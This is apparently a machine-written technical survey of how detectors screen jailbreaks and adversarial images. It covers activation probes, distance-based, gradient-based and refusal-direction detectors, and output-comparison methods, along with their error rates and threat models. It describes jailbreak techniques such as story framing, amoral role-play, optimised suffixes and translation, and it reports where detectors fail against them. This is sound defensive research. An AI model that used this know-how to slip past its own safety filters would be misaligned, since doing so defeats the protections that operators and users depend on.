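# White-box and black-box detectors of adversarial inputs: what each assumes and how that affects deployment

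## What a detector reads and what it learned from

A detector of adversarial inputs is a program that screens what people send to an AI model, called the protected model, and flags whatever looks like an attack so that the operator can block it or pass it on for closer inspection. Research has concentrated on protecting image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, and large language models, which write text in reply to a prompt.

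Someone can alter the image of a stop sign so slightly that a person would see no difference, but a car's sign classifier reports a speed limit. A detector in front of the classifier should flag that image so that the car can slow down or rely on its map. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison may answer when the user puts the same question inside a story about a chemist and an apprentice. A detector should flag the story so that the user gets a stock refusal instead.

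The alternative to detection is to make the model itself robust, so that it classifies the altered stop sign correctly or refuses the disguised request. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attribute the early interest in detection to the lack of any defence that could classify adversarial examples correctly. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, point out that a robust classifier can also serve as a detector if it is used to flag every input on which it disagrees with an ordinary classifier. However, ordinary mistakes by either classifier then raise false alarms.

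### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

Let x be an image and f(x) the category that a classifier assigns to it. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, define an adversarial example as a second image x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The double bars stand for the distance between the two images, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Carlini and Wagner list three ways to measure this distance: the number of pixels that differ (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2) and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). Under an L∞ bound of 8, the brightness of every pixel may change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. Yet one attack of that size cut the accuracy of a classifier trained by Aldahdooh and colleagues from 89% to below 1% on test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection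 of small colour photographs in ten categories.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines the attack formally. The attacker starts with a harmful request that the model would refuse and transforms it into another prompt. The attack succeeds if a judge rules that the model's response fulfils the original request. The judge compares the response with the original request, not the transformed prompt, because the transformation may have made the wording unrecognizable.

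That definition sets no limit ε on how much the input may change. A jailbreak may translate the request, encode it or bury it in pages of fiction, whereas the classic adversarial image has to stay close to a benign one. A jailbreak detector therefore cannot rely on finding traces of a small disturbance, as an image detector can. Whether a prompt counts as a jailbreak also depends on what the developer wanted the model to refuse, so two companies could label the same prompt differently.

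### What there is to read inside a model

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights that training has fixed, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, layer i computes

Fⁱ(x) = ReLU(Aⁱ · Fⁱ⁻¹(x) + bⁱ),

where Aⁱ holds the weights, bⁱ the offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The results in the intermediate layers are the activations. The last layer yields one raw score per category, called a logit, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into output probabilities that add up to one. A language model works on the same plan, except that its "categories" are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and it computes a new set of probabilities for each token it writes.

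A detector can also read gradients. A gradient measures how much a chosen number, such as the probability of one category, would change in response to a small change in each part of the input or each weight. The model does not produce gradients in normal use, so getting them requires a second calculation that runs backwards through the layers.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors boil an input down to one number. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this score as s(x; R), where x is the input and R is the reference data from which the detector learned. To turn the score into a decision, the operator collects a second set of inputs C, the calibration data, all of them benign. The operator then chooses a tolerable share α of false alarms and sets the threshold at

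τ = Q₁₋α({s(x; R) : x ∈ C}),

the (1 − α) quantile of the benign scores. With α = 0.05, that is the score which 95% of the calibration inputs do not exceed. The detector flags any input that scores above τ. Tehabsim and colleagues test at α = 5%, for comparison with earlier work, and at a stricter 1%. Since C contains no attacks, a detector that learned from attacks and one that never met any can set their thresholds in exactly the same way.

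Suppose ten benign inputs score 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 60 and 90, and five attacks score 50, 55, 70, 80 and 95. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Three choices of α give three different detectors out of the same scores:

| α | Threshold | Benign inputs flagged | Attacks flagged | FPR | TPR |
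|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 60, 90 | all five | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 70, 80, 95 | 10% | 60% |
| 0% | 90 | none | 95 | 0% | 20% |

The false positive rate equals α here only because it is measured on the same ten inputs used to set the threshold. On new traffic, it can differ from α.

A third measure, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input. Pairing each of the five attacks with each of the ten benign inputs gives 50 pairs, and the attack scores higher in 44 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1. Because AUROC is the same in every row of the table, it can be used to compare scores before anyone has picked a threshold. But an operator has to choose one row, usually near the bottom because attacks are rare in ordinary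 traffic, and AUROC does not measure how well the detector performs at that threshold.

Published detection rates also differ in which inputs count as attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only the altered images that fooled the classifier. Tehabsim and colleagues count every attack prompt, whether or not it would have worked, because their manual audit found that the available labels did not reliably track actionable harm. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails separate from Xu and colleagues' survey, report both the share of attacks that get past the guardrail (one minus the TPR) and the share that get past it and also draw a harmful answer from the model.

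The share of attacks that succeed against a filtered model can be much lower than the share the filter misses. With a filter based on perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model) in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 23.9% of attacks succeeded on average across nine attack methods. But the filter let 95.8% of the attacks through, and only 23.7% succeeded without it, so the low success rate was mainly due to the model's own refusals.

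### Two questions about any detector

Detectors differ in what they read when an input arrives and in what they learned from beforehand. These two properties are independent, although surveys have tended to organise the field around one or the other.

The surveys of image detectors mostly sort them by what they learn from. Miller and colleagues separate supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples of both attacks and clean inputs, from unsupervised ones, which learn from clean inputs alone and flag inputs that differ from them. They then divide the unsupervised group by whether the detector has an explicit null hypothesis, meaning a statistical model of clean inputs that can be used to calculate how unusual a new input is. Aldahdooh and colleagues also start by separating supervised from unsupervised detectors, then sort by technique into three supervised families and six unsupervised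 ones. Their categories don't separate detectors by how much access to the classifier they need. The supervised heading "auxiliary model", for example, includes one detector that reads only the image and another that computes gradients at every layer of the classifier.

Surveys of jailbreak defences have tended to focus on where a defence intervenes more than on what it learned from. Wang and colleagues classify guardrails along six dimensions, including the stage at which the guardrail intervenes and whether it works without access to the model's internals. None of the six covers whether the guardrail learned from attacks. Xu and colleagues sort defences by their stage in the pipeline.

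The two questions give four combinations. A white-box detector reads the protected model's activations, gradients or weights, while a black-box detector reads none of these but may use the model's outputs. The table gives one example of each combination, all detectors for image classifiers from Aldahdooh and colleagues' survey.

| | Supervised: learned from attacks and clean inputs | Unsupervised: learned from clean inputs only |
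|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | Metzen and colleagues' detector, a classifier attached to one layer of the protected model | NIC (neural-network invariant checking), which models normal activations layer by layer |
| **Black-box** | Gong and colleagues' detector, a separate classifier that reads only the image | Feature squeezing, which compares the model's predictions for an image and for a simplified copy |

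Language models also have detectors in all four cells. One example of a white-box supervised detector is the linear probe in Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It learned from 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a white-box unsupervised detector, a network that learns to reconstruct the internal representations of safe inputs and flags any input it reconstructs badly. Meta's Prompt Guard is a black-box supervised text classifier. The perplexity filter is black-box and unsupervised because it needs no attack examples to compute its score.

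The rows are fairly distinct, but the supervised and unsupervised columns overlap. Miller and colleagues argue that a nominally unsupervised detector becomes supervised once its designer uses labelled attacks to choose its settings, and they find published detectors tuned this way. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) classifies a detector based on Mahalanobis distance (a distance that accounts for how the data spread) as supervised for much the same reason. The detector models each category from ordinary training data alone, but it learns from labelled anomalies how much weight to give each layer.

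FrameShield, a jailbreak detector from *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), has two versions. Both measure how far a prompt's internal representation lies from a reference built on about 1,200 benign prompts. One version always reads the last hidden layer. The other uses harmful as well as benign prompts to choose its layer, which adds a small amount of supervision.

A detector said to have learned from attacks may have been trained on plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. The 800 malicious prompts used to build Tehabsim and colleagues' probe came from collections of harmful requests and instructions, and the researchers did not use their test jailbreaks to choose which layer to probe. Such a probe has learned what harmful requests look like inside the model, but it still has to recognise them when they are disguised.

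### The ladder of access

"Reads internals" and "reads no internals" are the two halves of a longer ladder, and each rung asks something different of the detector's operator.

The detectors that need the least access read only the input. Prompt Guard and Gong and colleagues' image classifier both work this way, and either could be placed in front of a model the operator knows nothing about. A detector is model-independent if it uses nothing from the protected model, not even its outputs.

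A detector with more access also reads the model's outputs. Which outputs it can read depends on the provider. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that commercial models typically return only their output and sometimes its probability. Llama Guard needs only the text. It is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts or conversations as harmful, and it can judge a chatbot's answer together with the prompt that led to it. Feature squeezing needs the probabilities, because it measures how far they shift between the original image and the simplified copy.

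The next level is a substitute model. An operator who cannot access the protected model's internals can run another model and read that instead. Wang and colleagues' perplexity filter did this, scoring prompts with Llama-2-7B while the protected models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B. A substitute needs nothing from the protected model's owner, so it would belong at the lowest level if permission were the only criterion, and a detector that relies on a substitute alone is still model-independent. It ranks higher because it can supply the kind of information that internal detectors use, though from a different model. This could work because of transferability, which Carlini and Wagner describe as the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, even when the two learned from different data. If attacks transfer between models, their traces may too, though this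 is not guaranteed.

Activations are the next level of access. The protected model already computes them when it processes the input, but the operator must either run the model or persuade its owner to expose them. Gradients are the highest level because they also require a backward pass. GradSafe detects jailbreaks by comparing a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.

Writers disagree about where on this scale "white-box" begins. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for outside experts who test models before release. It labels access to logits, token probabilities and a view of the activations "grey-box" and reserves "white-box" for full access, including gradients. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also counts intermediate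 representations as grey-box. For detectors, the distinction between outputs and activations matters more in practice, because a customer of a commercial model may get probabilities, but activations usually stay with whoever runs the model. A detector that reads activations is white-box in the sense of the table above.

### Two meanings of "white-box"

The larger confusion is over whose access "white-box" describes. In the guardrail survey by Wang and colleagues, it describes the access a guardrail needs to the model. In Miller and colleagues' survey, it describes an attacker who has full knowledge of the classifier and of any defence on top of it. Xu and colleagues define it separately for attackers and defenders. Their white-box attacker can use the model's parameters and gradients to craft prompts, and their white-box defender can retrain the model or monitor its internal representations.

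A detector's access to the model it protects and an attacker's knowledge of the detector vary independently. Suppose a company secretly runs a probe on its own chatbot's activations, and a user pastes in a jailbreak copied from a forum. The detector is white-box, but the attacker knows nothing about it. Prompt Guard, by contrast, is a black-box detector because it reads none of the protected model's internals. But Meta has put it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, so an attacker who learns that a service relies on it can download it and study all of its internals.

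To keep the two apart it helps to grade the attacker's knowledge of the detector by itself. Carlini and Wagner, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, use three levels:

- A zero-knowledge attacker targets the protected model and does not know that a detector is there.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
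- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters too, and can try to fool the detector and the model at once.

Aldahdooh and colleagues define the middle level slightly more narrowly, as an attacker who knows the type of detector and the features it uses but not its architecture. An attacker at either of the upper levels who designs inputs to pass the detector is called adaptive.

Zero knowledge is the easiest test for a detector, and Carlini and Wagner treat a detector that fails it as failing the two harder tests as well. Researchers disagree about which of the harder tests a detector should have to pass. Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker may know everything about the classifier, but find it less plausible that the attacker also knows everything about the detector, partly because the attacker may have no way to query the detector.

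The label on an experiment does not always make clear how much the attacker knew about the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues compare eight image detectors against white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks, but they use those terms for the attacker's knowledge of the classifier. Every attacker in the comparison had zero knowledge of the detectors. The comparison therefore did not test whether any of the eight resists a white-box attack on the detector itself.

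## Detectors that read the model's internal states

A jailbreak can read like an innocent story, and an adversarial image can look the same as the original, but neither works unless it changes what the model computes. A classifier's answer depends on the activations in its last hidden layer, so if it mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign, those activations must differ from the ones the unaltered sign produced. If a language model refuses a plain request but answers the same request inside a story, its activations for the two prompts must diverge somewhere before the answer. Builders of white-box detectors conclude that an attack should leave a trace inside the model even when the input looks harmless. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) hypothesize that adversarial prompts produce distinct patterns in a language model's hidden representations, whatever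 the output looks like.

An attack differs internally from the input the attacker started with, but a detector doesn't have that input to compare. It has to distinguish the attack from every benign input. If an altered stop sign produced exactly the same activations as a real speed-limit sign, the classifier would be wrong and its activations would look normal. White-box detection therefore also assumes that attacks reach the wrong answer through activations that benign inputs don't produce.

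For images, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, 2017) base that claim on the data manifold, the thin region that real pictures occupy among all possible images. Turning a handwritten 3 into a real 8 means moving along the manifold, which visibly changes the strokes. A change that alters the model's label but not the content should therefore push the image off the manifold. They acknowledge that the altered image may still land near the wrong category's region, where it is hard to tell from a genuine member.

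A jailbreak contains a harmful request but gets the kind of answer that benign prompts get. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore expect a jailbreak's activations to lie near those of harmful requests in some layers and near those of benign prompts in others. They expect a benign prompt's activations to stay near those of other benign prompts in every layer.

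### Classifiers on top of activations

The most direct way to look for traces of an attack in a model's activations is to train a small classifier on them. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues did this for images in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, then attacked it to make one adversarial version of every training image. They froze the network's weights, connected a small detector network to one of its layers, and trained the detector to output the probability that an image was adversarial.

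The test sets were half clean and half adversarial, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector was more than 90% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%, and more than 80% accurate against those that cut it below 30%. The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector.

On larger photographs from ten categories of ImageNet, the detector was at least 85% accurate except against an iterative attack at its smallest setting, where it performed at chance. But a detector trained on a larger setting of the same attack was 78% accurate on the smallest one, so the attack left a detectable trace at that setting that the first detector had not learned to recognize.

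Language-model developers usually attach something far smaller, a linear probe. The operator runs labelled prompts through the model and records x, the activations at a chosen layer, often at the last token of the prompt, because that token's activations draw on all the tokens before it. Training then finds one weight for each activation, collected in w, and one offset b, so that

p = σ(w·x + b)

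comes out close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for benign prompts. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Take a layer with just three activations, x = (2, −1, 0.5), and suppose training produced w = (1, −0.5, 2) and b = −2. Then w·x = 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5, the offset brings this down to 1.5, and p = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

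The weight vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a prompt's activations lie along it. This can only work if a flat boundary separates attacks from benign prompts. The probe has few parameters to learn in exchange for this restriction. A layer of 4,096 activations requires 4,097, one weight per activation plus a bias.

Kadali and Papalexakis compress the activations before classifying them. For each layer, they stack the activations of all their prompts into a three-way table (prompt by token position by activation) and approximate it as a sum of 20 simple components. Each component has one entry per prompt, so 20 numbers represent each prompt, and a classifier of the form above takes those numbers in place of x. They tested eight models: base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, a Llama 3.1 with its safety training undone,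 and Mamba, which uses a different architecture. Benign prompts and jailbreaks separated well in all eight, from early layers on.

The jailbreaks were instructions in ordinary language, such as telling the model to play a character with no morals, and none came from programs that search for an effective prompt automatically. Zhang and colleagues point out that even detectors that compare prompt embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) can be almost perfect on simple hand-written jailbreaks. The good separation therefore confirms that these jailbreaks leave a trace in the model's internal states, but it gives little reason to choose a detector that reads those states over one that reads the text.

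Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers to block jailbreaks in the Llama model that no longer had its safety training, by skipping every layer whose classifier put the probability of a jailbreak above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. Skipping only the attention component, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, stopped 61 jailbreaks and preserved 92 benign answers. They counted truncated or incoherent text as a stopped jailbreak, so some of the 78 may be cases where skipping layers broke the model.

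### Distance from normal activations

The unsupervised alternative is to measure how far a new input's activations depart from normal ones. Feinman and colleagues did so with density. When the classifier assigns an image x to some category, they compare its activations in the last hidden layer, φ(x), with those of every training image xᵢ in that category:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / h²).

A training image adds almost 1 to the sum if its activations are very similar to the input's, and almost nothing if they are dissimilar. The parameter h sets how close activations must be to count as similar. A low total means that few real members of the category have activations like the input's.

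Density fails when an adversarial image lands close to real members of the wrong category, so Feinman and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty: they ran the classifier 50 times with random units switched off and recorded how much the output varied. Each measure can detect images that the other misses. With an attack that pushed CIFAR-10 images well past the boundary between categories, uncertainty was higher than for the original image in only 4.0% of cases, but density was lower in 98.8%. A classifier that combined the two measures and was trained on adversarial examples reached an AUROC of 0.926 on handwritten digits, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on photographs of house numbers.

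Computing the density means keeping the activations of all the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced them with a summary: the mean activations μ꜀ of each category c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all categories, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category mean,

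d²(x) = min꜀ (f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀),

where f(x) stands for the activations of x. (Lee and colleagues use the negative of this number as a measure of confidence.)

Suppose a layer has two activations. Stop signs average (0, 0), speed-limit signs average (12, 0), and the covariance matrix is

Σ = [5 4; 4 5],

with the semicolon separating its rows. Each activation has a variance of 5, and the covariance of 4 means that the two usually rise and fall together. For an image that differs from a mean by (a, b), the formula works out to (5a² − 8ab + 5b²)/9. Here are two images:

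| Image | Activations | Straight-line distance to stop-sign mean | d² to stop signs | d² to speed limits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 2 | 74 | 2 |
| Q | (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8 | 40 | 8 |

Q is closer than P to the average stop sign in a straight line, but it is more unusual because one of its activations is high while the other is low. If the activations of stop signs follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 37% of clean stop signs are more unusual than P, and fewer than 2% are more unusual than Q. A threshold of 6 would flag Q, pass P and raise a false alarm on about 5% of clean stop signs.

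Lee and colleagues assume that each category's activations follow a bell curve, with a covariance shared across categories. They justify this by showing that a softmax classifier assigns the same probabilities as a model built on that assumption. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. As further support, they found that assigning each image to the category with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the original classifier.

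The full detector measures the distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum, with weights fitted on labelled attacks. It also uses gradients to change each image slightly before scoring it. AUROC ranged from 0.776 to 0.999 across two network architectures, three image datasets and four attacks. It was at least 0.996 against the simplest attack, which changes the image in a single step. The lowest scores were against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image across a category boundary.

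MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics), Zhang and colleagues' detector for language models, also looks for departures from normal, but it ranks known prompts by their closeness to a new one instead of using the distances themselves. A small change to a model's architecture can alter its activations completely, so a distance measured in one model means little in another. The ranking should be more stable.

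The operator first collects 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts as anchors. The malicious anchors are plain harmful requests, so MTK needs no jailbreak examples. The operator runs all 1,600 through the protected model and stores the last token's activations at every layer. When a new prompt arrives, MTK ranks the anchors at each layer from nearest to farthest from that prompt. The feature for that layer is the mean rank of the k nearest benign anchors.

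If k = 3 and the three nearest benign anchors have zero, one and four malicious anchors ahead of them, respectively, they stand at positions 1, 3 and 7, because each also has the nearer benign anchors ahead of it. The feature is the mean of these positions, (1 + 3 + 7)/3 ≈ 3.67. With no malicious anchors ahead of them, the positions would be 1, 2 and 3, and the feature would be 2, its lowest possible value. Zhang and colleagues use k = 10, for which the lowest value is 5.5.

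A model with 32 layers yields 32 such numbers for each prompt, which form its trajectory. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, then scores the trajectory. It cuts the data at random points until each item stands alone, and unusual items need fewer cuts. The forest learns only from benign trajectories. In a plot of jailbreaks from AutoDAN, an automatic jailbreak generator, the prompts lay closer to the malicious anchors around layers 16 to 20 and moved towards the benign ones after about layer 22. Zhang and colleagues had predicted trajectories of this kind.

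MTK was tested on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and ten jailbreak methods. These included GCG, which optimises a string of characters to add to the request; PAIR and TAP, in which another language model rewrites the prompt; and translation into Zulu. MTK's mean AUROC was 0.940, and it scored highest of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack.

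The results look weaker when measured by detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Against GCG, MTK flagged 93% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5% and 74% at 1%, but only 19% at 0.1%. The other two detectors in that comparison flagged 12% and 3% at 0.1%.

Zhang and colleagues state that the anchors and the test prompts come from different datasets, but some sources overlap. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, supplied the requests behind the test jailbreaks and part of the malicious anchors. OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, supplied a quarter of the benign anchors and also the prompts for a false-alarm test, of which MTK flagged only 2%. When Zhang and colleagues drew anchors from other combinations of datasets, mean AUROC on Llama-2 was 0.880, so the method does not depend on the overlap, though the overlap may have improved the headline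 figures.

### Known gradients and the refusal direction

Two other detectors look for a particular internal reaction to harmful requests. GradSafe, from Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, looks for it in the gradients. Its setup needs only two unsafe and two safe reference prompts:

1. Pair each reference prompt with the reply "Sure" and compute the loss, a number that is high when the model considers that reply improbable.
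2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every weight.
3. Cut the gradients into slices, one for each row and each column of the model's weight matrices. Llama-2-7B has about 2.5 million of them.
4. Average the two unsafe prompts' gradients in each slice and keep the slices where the unsafe prompts match this average much better than the safe ones do.

The match is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Xie and colleagues keep a slice if the unsafe prompts' mean similarity exceeds the safe prompts' by more than 1. Since no similarity can exceed 1, the safe prompts' gradients in those slices must on average point away from the unsafe reference. About 12% of the row slices and 4% of the column slices meet this threshold.

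GradSafe screens a new prompt by pairing it with "Sure", computing the gradients in the chosen slices and averaging their similarities to the unsafe reference. In the main experiments, it flagged prompts whose average was above 0.25.

Xie and colleagues compared GradSafe with Llama Guard, a version of the same Llama-2-7B trained on roughly 10,000 labelled prompts and responses. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe flagged 67% of the unsafe prompts and Llama Guard flagged 40%. About three-quarters of each detector's flags were correct. GradSafe also outperformed Llama Guard on XSTest, a set of short safe and unsafe prompts, although asking GPT-4 whether each prompt was safe gave a slightly better balance of misses and false alarms there. GradSafe used only four reference prompts, which suggests that the model's safety training had already organised its weights around the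 distinction between safe and unsafe prompts. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, but these tests mostly measure how well a detector recognises harmful requests, disguised or not.

The detector in *HiddenDetect* (2025) uses activations and needs no gradients. Its designers computed a refusal vector r, the direction in activation space that goes with replies such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". For a new prompt, HiddenDetect takes the activations h of the last token at a few selected layers and computes

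cos(h, r) = h·r / (‖h‖ ‖r‖),

the same cosine similarity as in GradSafe. It flags the prompt if the similarity passes a threshold. The design relies on a jailbreak producing some of the activity that normally leads to a refusal, even though the model ends up answering.

*HiddenDetect* reports how this activity changes from layer to layer in a version of LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text. Harmful and benign inputs overlap in the early layers. By layer 10 the harmful ones have shifted towards refusal, and the gap is widest at layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, many harmful inputs score lower on refusal than benign ones, so a detector that read only that layer would miss them.

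Zhang and colleagues later tested HiddenDetect on three collections of attacks that combine images and text. Its mean AUROC was 0.928 on LLaVA, compared with 0.940 for MTK, and 0.878 on Qwen-VL, a similar model from Alibaba, compared with 0.924 for MTK. HiddenDetect outperformed MTK on one collection with LLaVA, scoring 0.968 to MTK's 0.911.

### Entropy inside the prompt

Someone who wants to use neither a reference set of activations nor a refusal vector can measure how certain the model is about the next word while it reads the prompt. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, do this at intermediate layers with the logit lens, a technique that takes the activations at some layer, skips the layers that remain and applies the model's final output step directly. The result is a provisional set of probabilities p(v) for the next token v. Its entropy,

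H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v),

is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Repeating this at every position in the prompt gives a sequence of entropies for each layer.

The average entropy separated harmful prompts from benign ones well on Qwen3-8B (AUROC 0.889) but poorly on Gemma-7b (0.617). The trend in entropy along the prompt worked more consistently. One measure of this trend, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down and the entropies are 5.0, 4.6, 4.7, 4.1 and 3.8, three of the four steps go down, so the monotonicity is 0.75. Another measure, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of positions. In this example, entropy is lower at the later position in nine of the ten pairs and higher in one, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8.

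Nikolenko and colleagues tested three models, pairing each of two benign prompt sets with each of three harmful ones. At a layer about 69% of the way through the network, monotonicity had a mean AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.759 on Gemma-7b. Harmful prompts made entropy fall from token to token in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma, so the direction has to be estimated separately for each model.

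These results are weak evidence about jailbreaks, despite the paper's subtitle, *Detecting Jailbreaks from Entropy Dynamics*. Nikolenko and colleagues took harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT but did not check whether any of them drew a harmful answer. When they replaced the benign prompts with a JailbreakBench set designed to resemble harmful requests, the mean AUROC fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the harmless lookalikes as more suspicious than the harmful requests. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built more than whether it is harmful, and they present their method as a diagnostic, not a finished detector.

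### Access, layers and a model that stays put

All these methods need access to the protected model's activations, and GradSafe and Lee and colleagues' full detector need gradients as well.

These detectors also depend on reading the right part of the network, which varied between experiments. Metzen and colleagues got the best results from a middle layer against most attacks, but from a later one against DeepFool. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often gave a better score than the last layer. Kadali and Papalexakis could separate jailbreaks from benign prompts near the start of the network, while the refusal signal in LLaVA peaked more than two-thirds of the way through. Nikolenko and colleagues' entropy trend weakened at the final layer; on Gemma, the AUROC of Kendall's τ fell from 0.796 to 0.458.

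An operator can choose a layer by testing several on labelled attacks, but the chosen layer may work well only on those attacks. MTK avoids this problem by reading every layer. In tests on Llama-2 and Llama-3, using all layers worked best, using only the deeper half worked nearly as well, and using only the shallower half worked worse.

A good choice for one model may also be a poor one for the next. Zhang and colleagues' comparison shows how much this can matter. The table gives the mean AUROC over the same ten jailbreak methods:

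| Protected model | MTK | HiddenDetect | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.940 | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.944 | 0.584 | 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.473 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.380 |

MTK's designers ran these tests and had more reason to tune their own detector than its rivals. Still, tuning alone can't easily explain the differences within the GradSafe column. GradSafe does well on Llama-2, the model it was developed on, but worse than random scoring on Vicuna, a Llama-2 model with further training.

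GradSafe's scores on individual attacks explain the failure. Against an attack called SAA, it had an AUROC of 0.886 on Llama-2 and 0.012 on Vicuna. A value that close to zero means the gradients separated attacks from benign prompts almost perfectly, but GradSafe scored the attacks as safer. Reversing the score would not fix this, because on Vicuna GradSafe tended to score TAP's jailbreaks as less safe than benign prompts, with an AUROC of 0.683. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for a version of GradSafe on LLaVA, with AUROCs from 1.00 down to 0.06 across five attacks. These attacks do leave an internal trace, but its form can depend on both the attack and the model, so a detector that expects one form can score attacks as safer than benign prompts.

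Finally, the protected model has to stay as it was when the operator fitted the detector. A probe's weights, a category mean, a refusal vector and a stored anchor are all positions or directions in one model's activation space, and further training can shift everything in that space without updating the detector. Nikolenko and colleagues warn that even the direction of their entropy trend may need periodic re-estimation if the model is fine-tuned further. MTK is simple to update, since the operator can run the same 1,600 anchors through the new model and refit the isolation forest. A probe has to be retrained on its labelled prompts. In either case the operator also has to reset the threshold on benign inputs, because scores from the old model can no longer be used to estimate the detector's false-alarm rate on the new one.

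## Detectors that stay outside the model

A detector that reads none of the protected model's internals does not have to track that model's activation space, and supporters cite several other advantages. It can screen inputs for any model, including one that the operator only rents through an online service, and it can stay in place when the model changes. Outside experts can test it without access to the model, and if it reads only the input, it can block an attack before the model runs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on Astroware AI's guard model, argues that operators can update, calibrate and monitor a separate safety layer independently of the assistant it protects. Meng and Chen (2017) made a similar case for image classifiers in *MagNet*, arguing that their defence leaves the classifier untouched, while some others require the owner to change and retrain it.

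Only a detector that reads just the input has all of these advantages. If it also uses the model's outputs, the model has to run before the detector can decide. A new model may also respond differently to the same clean inputs, so the operator has to reset the detector's threshold whenever the model changes. But the outputs show how an input affects the model. An altered stop sign still looks like a stop sign, but the classifier's probabilities for it may reveal the attack.

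### Comparing the model's answers

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) simplifies an image in ways that should not matter to the classifier and measures how much the prediction changes. It assumes that simplification disrupts an attack more than it disrupts the image itself. One method stores each pixel with fewer levels of brightness. For handwritten digits, two levels are enough. If black is 0 and white is 1, an attack that raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect, because both values round to 0. Another method replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks.

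The detector runs the classifier on the original image x and on the squeezed copy, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁.
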